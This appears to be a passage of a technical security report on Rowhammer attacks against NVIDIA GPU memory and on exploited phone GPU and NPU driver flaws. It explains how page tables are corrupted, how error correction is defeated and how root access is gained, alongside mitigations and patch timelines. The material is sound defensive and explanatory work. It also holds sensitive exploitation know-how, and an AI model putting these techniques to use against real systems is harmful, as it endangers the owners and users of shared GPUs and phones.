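Activating decoy rows leaves less time to activate the aggressor row. The early GPU attacks activated 24 rows in each refresh interval, one aggressor and 23 decoys. Over 32 milliseconds, the aggressor was activated about 16,800 times, barely more than the minimum needed to flip a bit, so only the weakest cells flipped.

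### GPUHammer ruins a model's accuracy

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated Rowhammer on a discrete GPU for the first time. GPU memory responds more slowly than main memory and refreshes more often, which leaves less time for hammering. The researchers compensated by sending reads from many threads in parallel. NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses share a bank, but an attacker can work it out by timing reads, because two reads from different rows of one bank take longer than two from different banks.

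The target was an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. According to Hu and colleagues, about 30 hours of hammering in four banks produced only eight bit flips. Tom's Hardware reports in *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* that this was enough to reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

A flipped bit can do this much damage because a weight stored as a 16-bit floating-point number has five exponent bits, which set its magnitude. Flipping the highest of them turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which overwhelms all the other weights in its sum.

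The attack has limited use because the attacker must share the GPU with the victim and gains nothing beyond the damage done. It also works only when error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra memory bits to detect or repair flips, is switched off. In July 2025 NVIDIA advised customers to switch ECC on.

### GPUBreach redirects a page table

The same University of Toronto group then attacked the GPU's page tables. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues used a single bit flip on an A6000, again with ECC off, to read and write all of the GPU's memory.

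A page-table entry stores the physical location as a page-frame number, which is the physical address without its last 12 bits. Those bits only identify a byte within a 4 KB page. Flipping the lowest bit of the page-frame number therefore moves the destination by 4 KB, flipping the next bit moves it by 8 KB, and so on. The flip that Lin and colleagues chose moved it by 16 MB.

The attacker corrupts an entry in its own page table, so an address that used to lead to the attacker's data now leads to a different location in memory. The attack succeeds if that location holds another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker can then edit that table as if it were ordinary data and point its addresses at any part of the GPU's memory.

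This works only if the attacker can control where the driver puts two page tables. One must lie on a known weak cell, since Rowhammer can flip only weak cells. The other must be at the address the corrupted entry will point to. Nine of the 34 flips that the researchers found in six banks were at suitable positions within an entry.

NVIDIA's driver doesn't normally allow such placement. It keeps page tables together in 2 MB regions and puts the first region well away from user data, so the attacker has no neighbouring rows to hammer. Later regions come from the same pool as user data, but the driver creates one only when the previous region is full. An entry for a standard page takes 16 bytes and maps 2 MB of data, so filling a region takes an enormous amount of memory:

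2 MB ÷ 16 bytes = 131,072 entries

131,072 entries × 2 MB = 256 GB

The A6000 has 48 GB, and even NVIDIA's much newer B200 has about 180 GB. Lin and colleagues reduced the requirement to 1 GB by making the driver waste table space. If a program asks for 2 MB plus 4 KB of unified virtual memory, the extra 4 KB gets its own small page, and the driver sets aside a whole 4 KB table for that page's single entry. After 508 such requests, the driver has created 508 of these tables and four more that list them. Together, the tables take up exactly 2 MB (512 × 4 KB), and the data takes up about 1 GB (508 × 2 MB).

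The attacker also has to know when the driver creates a region. To detect this, the attacker fills the GPU's memory almost completely, so that a new region forces the driver to move other data to main memory, which causes a measurable delay. Just before the next region is due, the attacker frees the 2 MB that contain the weak cell, and the driver puts the new region there.

Attempts to corrupt an entry in a useful way succeeded 44% of the time, and the whole process took 17 seconds on average. Finding the weak cells beforehand took about three hours per usable flip.

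### Stolen keys and a sabotaged library

Lin and colleagues first used their access to all of the GPU's memory to steal encryption keys from programs running cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant encryption. The attacker had to know where in memory to find a private key, because the key stayed there for only about 0.6 milliseconds and copying all of the memory took more than ten seconds.

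To locate the key, the attacker filled free memory with a recognisable pattern and waited for the victim to run. CUDA overwrites freed memory with zeros, so the victim's pages stood out, and only about 100 pages were left to check. Clearing memory prevents leaks like LeftoverLocals, but here it helped the attacker find the key. The attacker then watched for the victim's next memory allocation and copied a likely page at that moment. The attack recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 runs.

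Lin and colleagues next targeted cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. They searched 5,436 of its branches, the points where a program chooses what to do next, by disabling large parts of the code, checking whether a model's accuracy fell, and narrowing down which part was responsible. In under two hours they found one branch whose removal cut the accuracy of all five image-recognition models tested to about 0.1%, with little effect on their speed.

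| Model | Accuracy before the change | Effect on running time |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80% | 6.6% faster |
| DenseNet161 | 77% | 2.9% faster |
| VGG16 | 72% | 4.3% faster |
| InceptionV3 | 70% | 6.6% faster |
| AlexNet | 57% | 1.3% slower |

The paper's introduction rounds the result to 0%. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time. The models kept running and giving valid-looking answers, and a check of their weights would have found nothing wrong. But an owner who tested a model on pictures with known labels would notice immediately.

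### How the driver's trust defeats the IOMMU

An attacker who can edit page-table entries can also point them at main memory instead of GPU memory. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can then reach all of main memory, including the operating system. If the IOMMU is on, the GPU can reach only the parts that the driver shares with it.

Lin and colleagues found that this was still enough. A small management processor on the GPU sends messages to the driver through one shared area. Each message includes its length in 4 KB blocks, and the driver copies that many blocks into a private buffer without checking that the length is within the buffer's limit of 16. A forged message with a larger length overruns the buffer and overwrites pointers stored after it. The driver later writes to an address taken from one of these pointers, so the attacker can choose which part of the operating system's memory it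 changes.

This makes the driver a confused deputy. The IOMMU works correctly throughout, because the GPU touches only memory it is allowed to touch, and the CPU does the forbidden writes. Lin and colleagues used these writes to change their own process's recorded identity to root, the Linux account with full rights.

The researchers assumed that the attacker would first learn some of the operating system's memory addresses through other known leaks. The attack also leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it, although the rest of the computer keeps running. It worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and on two other GPUs when the researchers simulated the bit flips. They found dozens of other places where the driver uses data from the GPU without checking it in the same way.

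### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two other teams developed attacks on GPU page tables independently, and all three groups presented their work at the same conference in 2026.

Hu and colleagues increased the number of flips by hammering the rows on both sides of the victim row. This is difficult on GDDR6 because rows with consecutive addresses aren't always next to each other on the chip. The team found the true neighbours, which were one to seven addresses away, by testing which rows could flip a known weak cell. The team also hammered several banks at the same time, which shortened the search.

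*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, also attacked the RTX 3060, a common desktop gaming card. The attack corrupts the page directory, which is one level above the page tables and records where each table is. After the flip, a directory entry points to a fake page table that the attacker has written into its own data, so the attacker controls the whole table.

| | GPUBreach | GDDRHammer | GeForge |
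|---|---|---|---|
| Flips found | 34 in six banks of an A6000 | 129 per bank on an A6000, on average | 1,171 on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000 |
| What the flip corrupts | Page table | Page table | Page directory |
| Control of main memory with the IOMMU on | Yes, through the driver | No | No |

The IOMMU must be off for this kind of attack, but a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes that as the default in BIOS settings, the options a computer loads before its operating system. Even with the IOMMU on, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can read and change other programs' data on the GPU.

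Sources disagree about how the IOMMU affects these attacks and how many bits GDDRHammer flips. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* says GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", which implies that disabling it makes the attack harder. But Wan and colleagues' slides list access to main memory under "Without IOMMU", and the GPUThor paper also says that both attacks need it off. That paper reports 94.8 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, while Hu and colleagues report 129.

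It is also unclear which cards are vulnerable. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, writes that the attack in the GDDRHammer study threatens both NVIDIA's Ampere cards, which include the A6000, and the newer Ada cards, but also says that researchers have demonstrated bit flips only on the RTX 3060 and the A6000, which are both Ampere. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards from the two generations, but their main finding is that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. Sims adds that no one has reported Rowhammer attacks outside the laboratory.

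### GPUThor makes flips common

Before GPUThor, bit flips on GPUs were rare, and turning on ECC stopped every published attack. GPUThor, which the Toronto researchers kept confidential until 25 August 2026, produces more flips and can work even with ECC on. It activates the aggressor row far more often than the decoys, as the best attacks on main memory already did.

Simply reading the aggressor row repeatedly doesn't work on a GPU, because when threads in the same warp read from one row, the GPU merges their reads into a single activation. Lin and colleagues avoided this by spreading the reads over different warps and different parts of the row. They suspect that GeForge, which was also designed to hammer some rows harder than others, lost most of its extra activations to this merging.

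GPUThor also found that TRR acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, whereas earlier attackers assumed it acted in every one. This leaves long periods in which the attacker can hammer without many decoys. GPUThor's pattern lasts six intervals. The first five contain 40 activations of the aggressor mixed with decoys, and the last contains only decoys, which push the aggressor out of the tracker. The pattern activates the aggressor about 110,000 times in 32 milliseconds, 6.6 times as many as in GPUHammer.

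The researchers hammered four banks on each of four Ampere workstation cards. They then repeated the GPUBreach attack with both patterns, with ECC off and the IOMMU on, and measured the total time, including the search for a weak cell.

| Card | Flips, GPUHammer pattern | Flips, GPUThor pattern | Flips per GB, GPUThor | Attack time, GPUHammer | Attack time, GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
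| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

For comparison, the highest cited figure for DDR4 main memory is about 550,000 flips per GB. The increase matters mainly because it puts flips closer together. ECC can repair a single flip in a small block of data, but with this many flips, some blocks contain two or three.

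### What error correction can and can't repair

A small example shows how ECC works. To protect the four data bits 1011, the memory stores them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and puts check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. It chooses the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

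The stored bits are 0110011. An eighth bit, here 0, makes the total number of ones even too. When the memory reads the data back, it adds up the numbers of the groups that now contain an odd number of ones. If one bit has flipped, the sum is that bit's position.

| Flipped positions | Odd groups | Sum | Total number of ones | What the ECC does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 5 | Odd | Flips position 5 back, which repairs the data |
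| 5 and 6 | 1 and 2 | 3 | Even | Detects two errors but can't repair them |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 4 | 4 | Odd | Flips position 4 and treats the data as repaired |

Three flipped bits look like a single flip at a different position, so the correction flips a fourth bit and the program receives the wrong data without a warning. Engineers call this kind of error-correcting code SECDED, for "single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting".

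NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code (ECC), but Lin and colleagues worked out that it uses one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. With ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within blocks of that size, most of them on the A5000.

### Taking control with error correction on

The researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. They hammered each of four banks for about a day, causing 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair and one triple flip that it repaired incorrectly.

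An attacker can already use the detected errors for sabotage, because on these cards each one stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. The paper reports about one error per hour (TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) says one every two hours). If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud servers found, the server would be down for about 5.5 hours a day. Repeated errors also use up a bank's spare rows. The A6000 marked itself as defective within 18 hours, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a free replacement.

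Lin and colleagues took control of the computer by using the delay of about 10 milliseconds between ECC detecting a double flip and the driver shutting down the GPU. During that time, GPU kernels still run and can use the corrupted data, including a corrupted page-table entry. The GPU can't allocate memory after an error, so the attacker has to place the second page table before the error, at the location where the corrupted entry will point. This was possible for 26 of the 94 errors.

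With the IOMMU off, the attacker can then give its process root rights by changing the process's identity in main memory, which takes less than 1 millisecond. The process keeps those rights after the GPU shuts down. With the IOMMU on, the attacker has to go through the driver, and the researchers didn't manage that within the 10 milliseconds.

The triple flip removes this limit because ECC treats it as a successful repair, so the GPU keeps running and the attacker has time to complete the GPUBreach attack on the driver. Lin and colleagues gained root privileges this way with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled.

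This result depends on a single triple flip, but the researchers hammered only four of the A6000's roughly 384 banks (estimated from the paper's figure of eight banks per GB). A patient attacker could search many more. Finding the usable flips took about four days because the attacker has to test bits one at a time to avoid triggering an error that would make the GPU replace the row. The attack itself then took less than two minutes.

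### NVIDIA's guidance and the cost of following it

NVIDIA published Security Notice 5873 on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), whose members share computers for research, summarises the advice for its own administrators. They should switch on ECC and the IOMMU together, check that the IOMMU actually restricts the GPU, and prefer data-centre cards where security matters most. They should also watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. OSG warns against relying on ECC alone and says a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

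In OSG's summary, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to control of the host. This is accurate for GDDRHammer, GeForge and the double-flip version of GPUThor, but too optimistic for GPUBreach and the triple-flip version of GPUThor, which both worked with the IOMMU on. The advice is still worth following, because an attacker who faces both protections needs a rare triple flip and a weakness in the driver.

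ECC slows these cards by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of their memory, which is 3 GB on an A6000. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. That may be reasonable for a customer who has the whole machine and trusts every program on it, but it is a poor default for shared machines, where speeding up one customer's work this way puts another customer at risk.

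The Toronto group reported both GPUBreach and GPUThor to Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Google paid a $600 reward for GPUBreach, a small sum for an attack that ends in root access. The papers don't mention any changes the companies made in response. GPUThor's researchers also told the provider of their rented cards that ECC was off.

Administrators can look for attacks by monitoring how many errors ECC corrects, since hammering causes far more errors than normal use does. However, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an attacker who already knows where the weak cells are can cause far fewer.

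### Newer cards and HBM

GPUThor produced bit flips only on Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6. The researchers also tested 1 GB of memory on each of a range of rented cards.

| Memory | Cards without flips |
|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere generation | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10 |
| GDDR6, Ada generation | RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada, L4, L40 |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | A30 |

Most of the large GPUs that train and run AI models in data centres use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of chips beside the processor. The A30 result is encouraging but covers only one model with an older version of HBM. HBM cards may have better protection against Rowhammer or may just need a different hammering pattern. GPUHammer's results made GDDR6 look much safer than it turned out to be a year later. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's 2025 notice suggests that the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell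 generations may all be affected.

Newer memory types, including HBM3 and GDDR7, have ECC inside the memory chip. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* says that Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically, so owners don't have to. It may still fail against several simultaneous flips, as similar protection has in DDR5 main memory. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also limit an error to the program that caused it, which makes sabotage harder but doesn't help when ECC fails to detect a triple flip.

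### Fixes beyond error correction

Only hardware makers can provide the most complete remedies. A memory chip could count the activations of every row and refresh the neighbouring rows before any cell reaches its limit, so an attacker could no longer use decoys to hide the attack. The GPU could also store a cryptographic check value with each page table and reject a table that has changed. Neither fix is likely to help owners of existing cards, and researchers have not yet measured how much such defences would slow GPUs.

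NVIDIA could also change its driver to keep all page tables away from user data, which would make them much harder to hammer. If the driver checked every number from the GPU before using it, that would block the route through the driver into the operating system, even if bits kept flipping. This check seems especially worthwhile because it would also protect the computer from a GPU that an attacker had taken over in some other way. Lin and colleagues reported the driver's weakness to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

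## Phone GPU driver flaws used in real attacks

Most of the attacks described so far have been carried out only in the laboratory, but attackers have used flaws in phone GPU drivers against real people. In June 2025 Qualcomm, which makes the Adreno GPUs in many Android phones, warned of signs that attackers were exploiting three flaws in its GPU software. More than a year later, hackers linked to Russian intelligence were still using one of them on phones without the fix. The attacker needs either a malicious app on the phone or a web page that first exploits a flaw in the browser.

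### Why attackers choose the GPU driver

Android runs every app in a sandbox, which blocks its access to other apps' data and most of the operating system. To escape, a malicious app must exploit a flaw in privileged software it can access. Android blocks apps from using most drivers, but nearly every app needs the GPU driver to draw its screen.

Driver mistakes are also dangerous because the driver constantly adds and removes memory pages that both the CPU and the GPU can use. If it tracks a page incorrectly, an app may keep access to memory that now belongs to the operating system.

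Hawkes (2020), of Google's security research team Project Zero, noted that GPU flaws also appeal to attackers because most Android phones use one of two GPU designs, Adreno or Arm's Mali. An attacker with one good flaw in each can escape the sandbox on most Android phones. Much of the GPU software is also closed-source, which helps flaws persist for years.

A GPU flaw can defeat protections that stop other attacks. Samsung's phones have a hypervisor, software that supervises the operating-system kernel and blocks forbidden changes to page tables and process identities. According to Pazukhin's *From graphics driver to root shell* (2026), from the security company Jamf, the hypervisor checks only the CPU's memory accesses. The GPU writes to main memory by DMA, and the SMMU settings on these phones let it reach the operating system's memory. Pazukhin thinks this is why many attack tools rely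 on flaws in a particular GPU instead of general Android flaws, which would work on more phones.

### A privileged command that an app could send

Qualcomm's *June 2025 Security Bulletin* (2025) describes both CVE-2025-21479 and CVE-2025-21480 as memory corruption from an unauthorised GPU command and rates the severity of both at 8.6 out of 10. It lists CVE-2025-21480 under Windows graphics.

*CVE 2025 21479*, an analysis by a researcher who wanted root access to a Samsung Galaxy S23, explains how the GPU could accept such a command. An Adreno GPU reads its commands from lists in memory. The driver writes the main list, at level 0, which directs the GPU to the app's own lists at higher levels. Some commands, including the one that sets which page tables the GPU uses, are valid only at level 0. Before carrying out one of these commands, the GPU's firmware checks the level of the list it came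 from.

The firmware checked only the last two bits of the level number. This was enough for older GPUs, whose levels ran from 0 to 3. Newer GPUs also have a level 4, whose last two bits are the same as those of 0.

| Level | Who writes the list | Level in binary | Last two bits | Privileged command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | 000 | 00 | Accepted |
| 1 | App | 001 | 01 | Refused |
| 2 | App | 010 | 10 | Refused |
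| 3 | App | 011 | 11 | Refused |
| 4 | App | 100 | 00 | Accepted by mistake |

The fix makes the firmware check three bits. The researcher found the flaw by comparing the April and May 2025 firmware, which had almost no other differences. This explanation may be incomplete, because Qualcomm's list of affected chips includes older ones, such as the Snapdragon 855, whose GPUs don't have the extra level.

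An app that can choose the GPU's page tables can supply its own, which may map any part of main memory. The app can then use the GPU to read or change the operating system's memory. Pazukhin found that each access took about a second, but an attacker needs only a few accesses to set up a faster method. The technique was nearly identical to one that Hawkes had published five years earlier for a similar Adreno flaw.

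Qualcomm received reports of these two flaws through Google's Android Security team on 24 January 2025, and of the third, CVE-2025-27038, on 10 March. It gave phone makers patches in May. The June bulletin cites Google's Threat Analysis Group for signs of "limited, targeted exploitation" but doesn't describe the attacks. SecurityWeek (2025) took this wording as a hint of commercial spyware. Positive Technologies' database entry *PT-2025-23468 · Qualcomm · Qualcomm Snapdragon* also mentions reports of people using CVE-2025-21479 to get root access on their own Meta Quest 3 headsets and Galaxy S23 phones.

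### From a web page to the operating system

A web page can reach CVE-2025-27038, a flaw in the user-mode part of the Adreno driver. Chrome runs a page's code in the renderer, a process with very few rights, and sends drawing requests to a separate GPU process. A certain series of graphics commands made the driver use memory it had already freed, which let attackers run their own code in the GPU process.

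*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers combined this flaw with two others. They used a flaw in Chrome to take over the renderer, CVE-2025-27038 to take over the GPU process, and CVE-2023-33106, in the kernel-mode part of the Adreno driver, to get into the operating system. Attackers also used a similar chain against phones with Mali GPUs, combining CVE-2025-6558 in Mali's user-mode driver with a flaw in the Linux kernel's timers.

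The Google analysts describe five flaws that attackers used to escape browser sandboxes in 2025, three of which involved GPU software. None of the escapes they found that year relied on a general weakness in the sandbox. Attackers seem to have turned to the phone's drivers because browsers have become harder to break.

Attackers were still using CVE-2025-27038 long after Qualcomm fixed it. ETV Bharat's *Russian-Linked Hackers Used Chrome And Qualcomm Flaws To Target Android Phones* (2026) reports that the security company Sekoia found it used in a campaign against phones in the US and Europe, with a focus on Ukraine. Sekoia attributes the campaign, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers put malicious code on real websites and built fake ones. Between 27 August and 3 September 2026, they also misused a Ukrainian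 analytics service that thousands of websites rely on.

*Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones* (Sharma, 2026) describes an attack that only required victims to open an infected page in an outdated version of Chrome. The attack then installed malware that stole cookies, saved logins, browsing history and Wi-Fi passwords. Phone makers had already had the Adreno patch for about 15 months, and phones with up-to-date software were safe.

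### The record through 2026

Besides the flaw in Chrome's Dawn, Google and Qualcomm have linked at least seven flaws in GPU or graphics software to attacks seen in 2025 and 2026.

| Flaw | Location | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-33106 | Adreno driver, kernel-mode part | Chain starting from a web page |
| CVE-2025-21479 | Adreno firmware | "Limited, targeted" attacks |
| CVE-2025-21480 | Adreno firmware, listed under Windows | "Limited, targeted" attacks |
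| CVE-2025-27038 | Adreno driver, user-mode part | The same chain as CVE-2023-33106, and the 2026 campaign |
| CVE-2025-6558 | Mali driver, user-mode part | Chain starting from a web page |
| CVE-2025-14174 | Chrome's graphics layer on Apple devices | Browser sandbox escape |
| CVE-2026-21385 | Qualcomm graphics component | "Limited, targeted" attacks |

The most recent of these flaws occurs when the software adds user-supplied data to a buffer without checking that it has room (The Hacker News, *Google Confirms CVE-2026-21385 in Qualcomm Android Component Exploited*, 2026). It affects well over 200 chipsets (Computer Weekly, *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack*, 2026).

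Attackers also exploit flaws in other parts of the phone. In June 2026, Google announced exploited flaws in Android's Framework, the layer that apps are built on. In September, it announced exploited flaws in the Pixel modem. The November update fixed 97 flaws in the operating-system kernel and chip components, including Mali and PowerVR GPUs, according to Focus.ua's *ОС Android нужно обязательно обновить в ноябре* (2026). The December update fixed another 85 Android flaws, and Google knew of no attacks using them, according to Infobae's *Google corrige 314 fallas de seguridad en Android y Chrome* (2026).

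Charrier and colleagues counted 15 zero-days (flaws that attackers use before a patch is available) in mobile operating systems in 2025, compared with 9 in 2024 and 17 in 2023. They don't give a separate figure for GPUs. These numbers are minimums, because attacks on a few chosen people are hard to detect and the analysts think attackers have become better at hiding.

### A Mali flaw that memory tagging missed

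GitHub researcher Man Yue Mo found a different kind of mistake in the Mali driver. *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* (2025) describes how an app could use it to take full control of a Pixel 8. Mo expected the attack to work on the Pixel 7 and 9 with small changes.

The Mali driver gives each app queues for its GPU commands and records which memory pages belong to each queue. If a queue had page A, an app could detach and reattach the queue to make the driver allocate page B and replace A with B in its records, even though the app still had A. When the app released A, the driver freed B instead, because B was the page in its records. The app could still read and write B after the driver freed it.

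Mo got the driver to reuse such a page as one of the GPU's page tables. The app could then edit the table to give the GPU access to the operating system's memory, which let the app change the operating system's code.

The Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), a feature of newer Arm processors, should make such errors very hard to exploit. It stores a small tag in the unused upper bits of a pointer (the number a program uses to find data) and another tag with the data. The CPU compares the tags at each access and allows the access if they match, for example if both are 5. When the software frees that memory, its tag changes, for example to 9, so the old pointer no longer works.

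The CPU makes this comparison only for its own memory accesses. When exploiting an earlier Mali flaw, CVE-2023-6241, Mo avoided the comparison by reaching freed memory through the GPU, which uses its own page tables and physical addresses instead of the CPU's tagged pointers.

With CVE-2025-0072, the app reached the freed page through the CPU, but MTE still didn't detect this. Mo isn't certain why, but the likely reason is that the driver had put the page directly into the app's page table, which let the app reach it without the operating system's tagged pointers. The app later changed the operating system through the GPU, where MTE doesn't apply.

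### Restricting and testing the driver

**Call filtering** blocks driver calls that ordinary apps don't need. Google first tried its filter for Mali on selected system apps and logged what it would have blocked, then extended it to all apps, with exceptions for developers. Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering* says the feature arrived in Android 16 QPR2 and is in place on the Pixel 6 to 9. Other phone makers can use it but must list the calls for their own drivers. The same method could restrict other drivers, such as those for Samsung's NPUs.

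The filter keeps attackers from reaching whole areas of code, including any undiscovered flaws there, but it would probably not have stopped the attacks above. The exploit for CVE-2025-0072 used calls that apps need for setting up command queues, and the forbidden Adreno command arrived as part of ordinary GPU work. CVE-2025-27038 and CVE-2025-6558 were in user-mode code, which the filter doesn't cover.

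Testing can find flaws before attackers do. Google and Arm used fuzzing, which sends software many unusual inputs, to find two memory errors in the Mali driver, CVE-2023-48409 and CVE-2023-48421. They found another, CVE-2024-0153, by testing the GPU's firmware. Fuzzing works best when a mistake causes a crash. The faulty level check on Adreno would have been harder to find this way, because the GPU carried out a command it should have rejected.

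**Memory-safe languages**, such as Rust, often prevent software from using freed memory or writing past the end of a buffer. Memory errors made up about 35% of the exploited zero-days in Google's count for 2025, so drivers written in such a language should have fewer exploitable flaws. But the language can't ensure that a driver gives the GPU the right physical page. Mo argues, in a passage quoted in LWN's *Man Yue Mo* (2024), that code managing memory must at some point use physical addresses directly, and that no language can make this completely safe. Nor would any language reject a level check that is one bit too short, because it is still valid code.

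**Checks in the browser** can protect a phone whose driver still has a flaw. For CVE-2025-6558, Google changed ANGLE, the part of Chrome that translates graphics commands, to reject the dangerous sequence of commands. Chrome users could get this protection without waiting for a new driver, but it doesn't stop a malicious app that calls the driver directly. ANGLE has flaws of its own, and Chrome's December 2026 update fixed critical memory errors in it.

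### The wait for a patch

A GPU fix goes from the chip company to the phone maker, which has to build and test an update for each model. Sometimes it also goes to a mobile carrier. The dates for four of the flaws show how much the wait can vary.

| Flaw | Reported to the GPU's maker | Maker's fix | Android security update |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6241, Mali | 15 November 2023 | 14 December 2023 | March 2024 |
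| CVE-2025-0072, Mali | 12 December 2024 | 2 May 2025 | May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-21479, Adreno | 24 January 2025 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21385, Qualcomm graphics | 18 December 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |

These dates don't include any delay before a phone's owner receives the update. Adam Boynton of Jamf told Computer Weekly that updates can take from days to months to reach companies' phones. For CVE-2025-21479, stack.watch's *GPU Micronode Memory Corruption via Unauthorized Command Execution* gives a US government deadline of 24 June 2025 to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product. Android's own update came more than a month after that deadline.

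Driver fixes can also fail to reach phones. GitHub describes a Pixel update that included other security changes from a new Mali driver but left one out, which could let a malicious app get root access. *mali csf exploit* describes another Mali flaw that Arm had fixed but that was still in the Pixel 7's firmware in January 2023.

During such a gap, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, as the researcher did with Qualcomm's firmware. Charrier and colleagues expected AI to speed up finding flaws and writing exploits in 2026, which would make each week of delay more dangerous. Qualcomm and Arm can shorten the wait by delivering patches sooner, but phone makers control the last step, and they eventually stop providing updates. Google plans to end security updates for the Pixel 6a in July 2027 and for the Pixel 7 that October.

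## NPU driver flaws and accelerators that bypass memory protection

Nearly every app needs the GPU driver, but few need to open the NPU driver directly, since a system service can submit their jobs. On some Samsung phones, any app can still open the NPU driver. *Dancing with Exynos Coprocessor*, by Jheng, Ramdhan and Pan, describes a month-long search for flaws in Exynos, Samsung's own phone chips, which are common in Europe, the Middle East and India. They found 13 flaws, 10 of them in the NPU's software. To exploit most of these, an attacker needs only a malicious app on the phone, with no special permissions.

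Even a driver without such mistakes may let an app use the accelerator as a confused deputy.

### How the Exynos NPU runs a job

In *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms*, a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Zhang, Wu and colleagues explained how this NPU works. Its cores do the arithmetic, directed by a control processor, which is a small 32-bit Arm core. The control processor's firmware is a simple operating system of its own.

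When an app opens the NPU, the driver copies the firmware into memory, switches the NPU on and creates a session to record the app's models and buffers. The app then makes ioctl calls to describe its model, list its input and output buffers and start the job. For each job, the driver puts a message in the mailbox, an area of main memory that it shares with the firmware. The message contains a command and the addresses of the weights and data, which are stored in other buffers. The firmware reads the message, starts the cores and writes a reply to the mailbox for the driver to read.

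The driver has to keep each session's records correct over many calls. Most of the flaws Samsung fixed in 2025 occur when a number from the app doesn't match those records, or when the driver keeps a pointer to memory it has freed.

### Wrong counts and double frees

CVE-2025-23107 is a missing length check. The driver copies a value for each buffer from its own record into a list that the app supplied. It takes the number of buffers from its own record and doesn't check that the app's list is long enough. If the record has eight entries and the list has three, the driver writes the last five values past the end of the list, into memory that holds something else (an out-of-bounds write).

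CVE-2025-23103 is an unbounded loop, with the lengths the other way round. The driver updates its own record from the app's list and repeats the step as many times as the app specifies. If the app's list has 8 entries and the record has 3, the driver treats whatever comes after the record as five more entries and changes it. As the code in STAR Labs' advisory on CVE-2025-23103 shows, each entry also contains a pointer that the driver follows. An attacker who controls the data there can therefore influence where the driver writes. (STAR Labs is the security company where Jheng, Ramdhan and Pan work.)

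A double free happens when software returns the same memory to the operating system twice. Suppose the driver frees block 7 and the operating system gives that block to another program's network connection. If the driver then frees block 7 again through its old pointer, the operating system marks the block as available and may give it to the attacker's app. The connection and the app then share the block, and each can overwrite data the other relies on.

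In CVE-2025-23095, an app could make the NPU driver free the same record twice by requesting a buffer that was too large. The driver rejected the request and freed its record of the buffer but kept the pointer, so its clean-up code later freed the record again. STAR Labs lists five affected chips, from the Exynos 1280 to the 2400.

| Flaw | Mistake | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23095 | Frees a record after an error and again during clean-up | Free it only during clean-up |
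| CVE-2025-23097 | Uses a number from 0 to 255 to pick an entry in a 20-entry table | Check the number |
| CVE-2025-23098 | Lets two functions release the same buffer at the same moment | Erase the pointer after the release |
| CVE-2025-23099 | Accepts a new, larger count for a queue without enlarging the queue | Refuse the second request |
| CVE-2025-23101 | Replaces two of three addresses from the app, then frees all three | Replace all three |
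| CVE-2025-23102 | Frees a list when a job stream stops but keeps the pointer | Erase the pointer |
| CVE-2025-23103 | Takes the number of repetitions from the app | Compare it with the driver's record |
| CVE-2025-23107 | Doesn't check the length of the app's list | Compare it with the driver's record |

Another flaw, CVE-2025-23100, can only crash the phone. Jheng and colleagues found part of it by sending random values in the call that starts the NPU. The firmware stopped responding, which crashed the phone.

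### From damaged memory to full control

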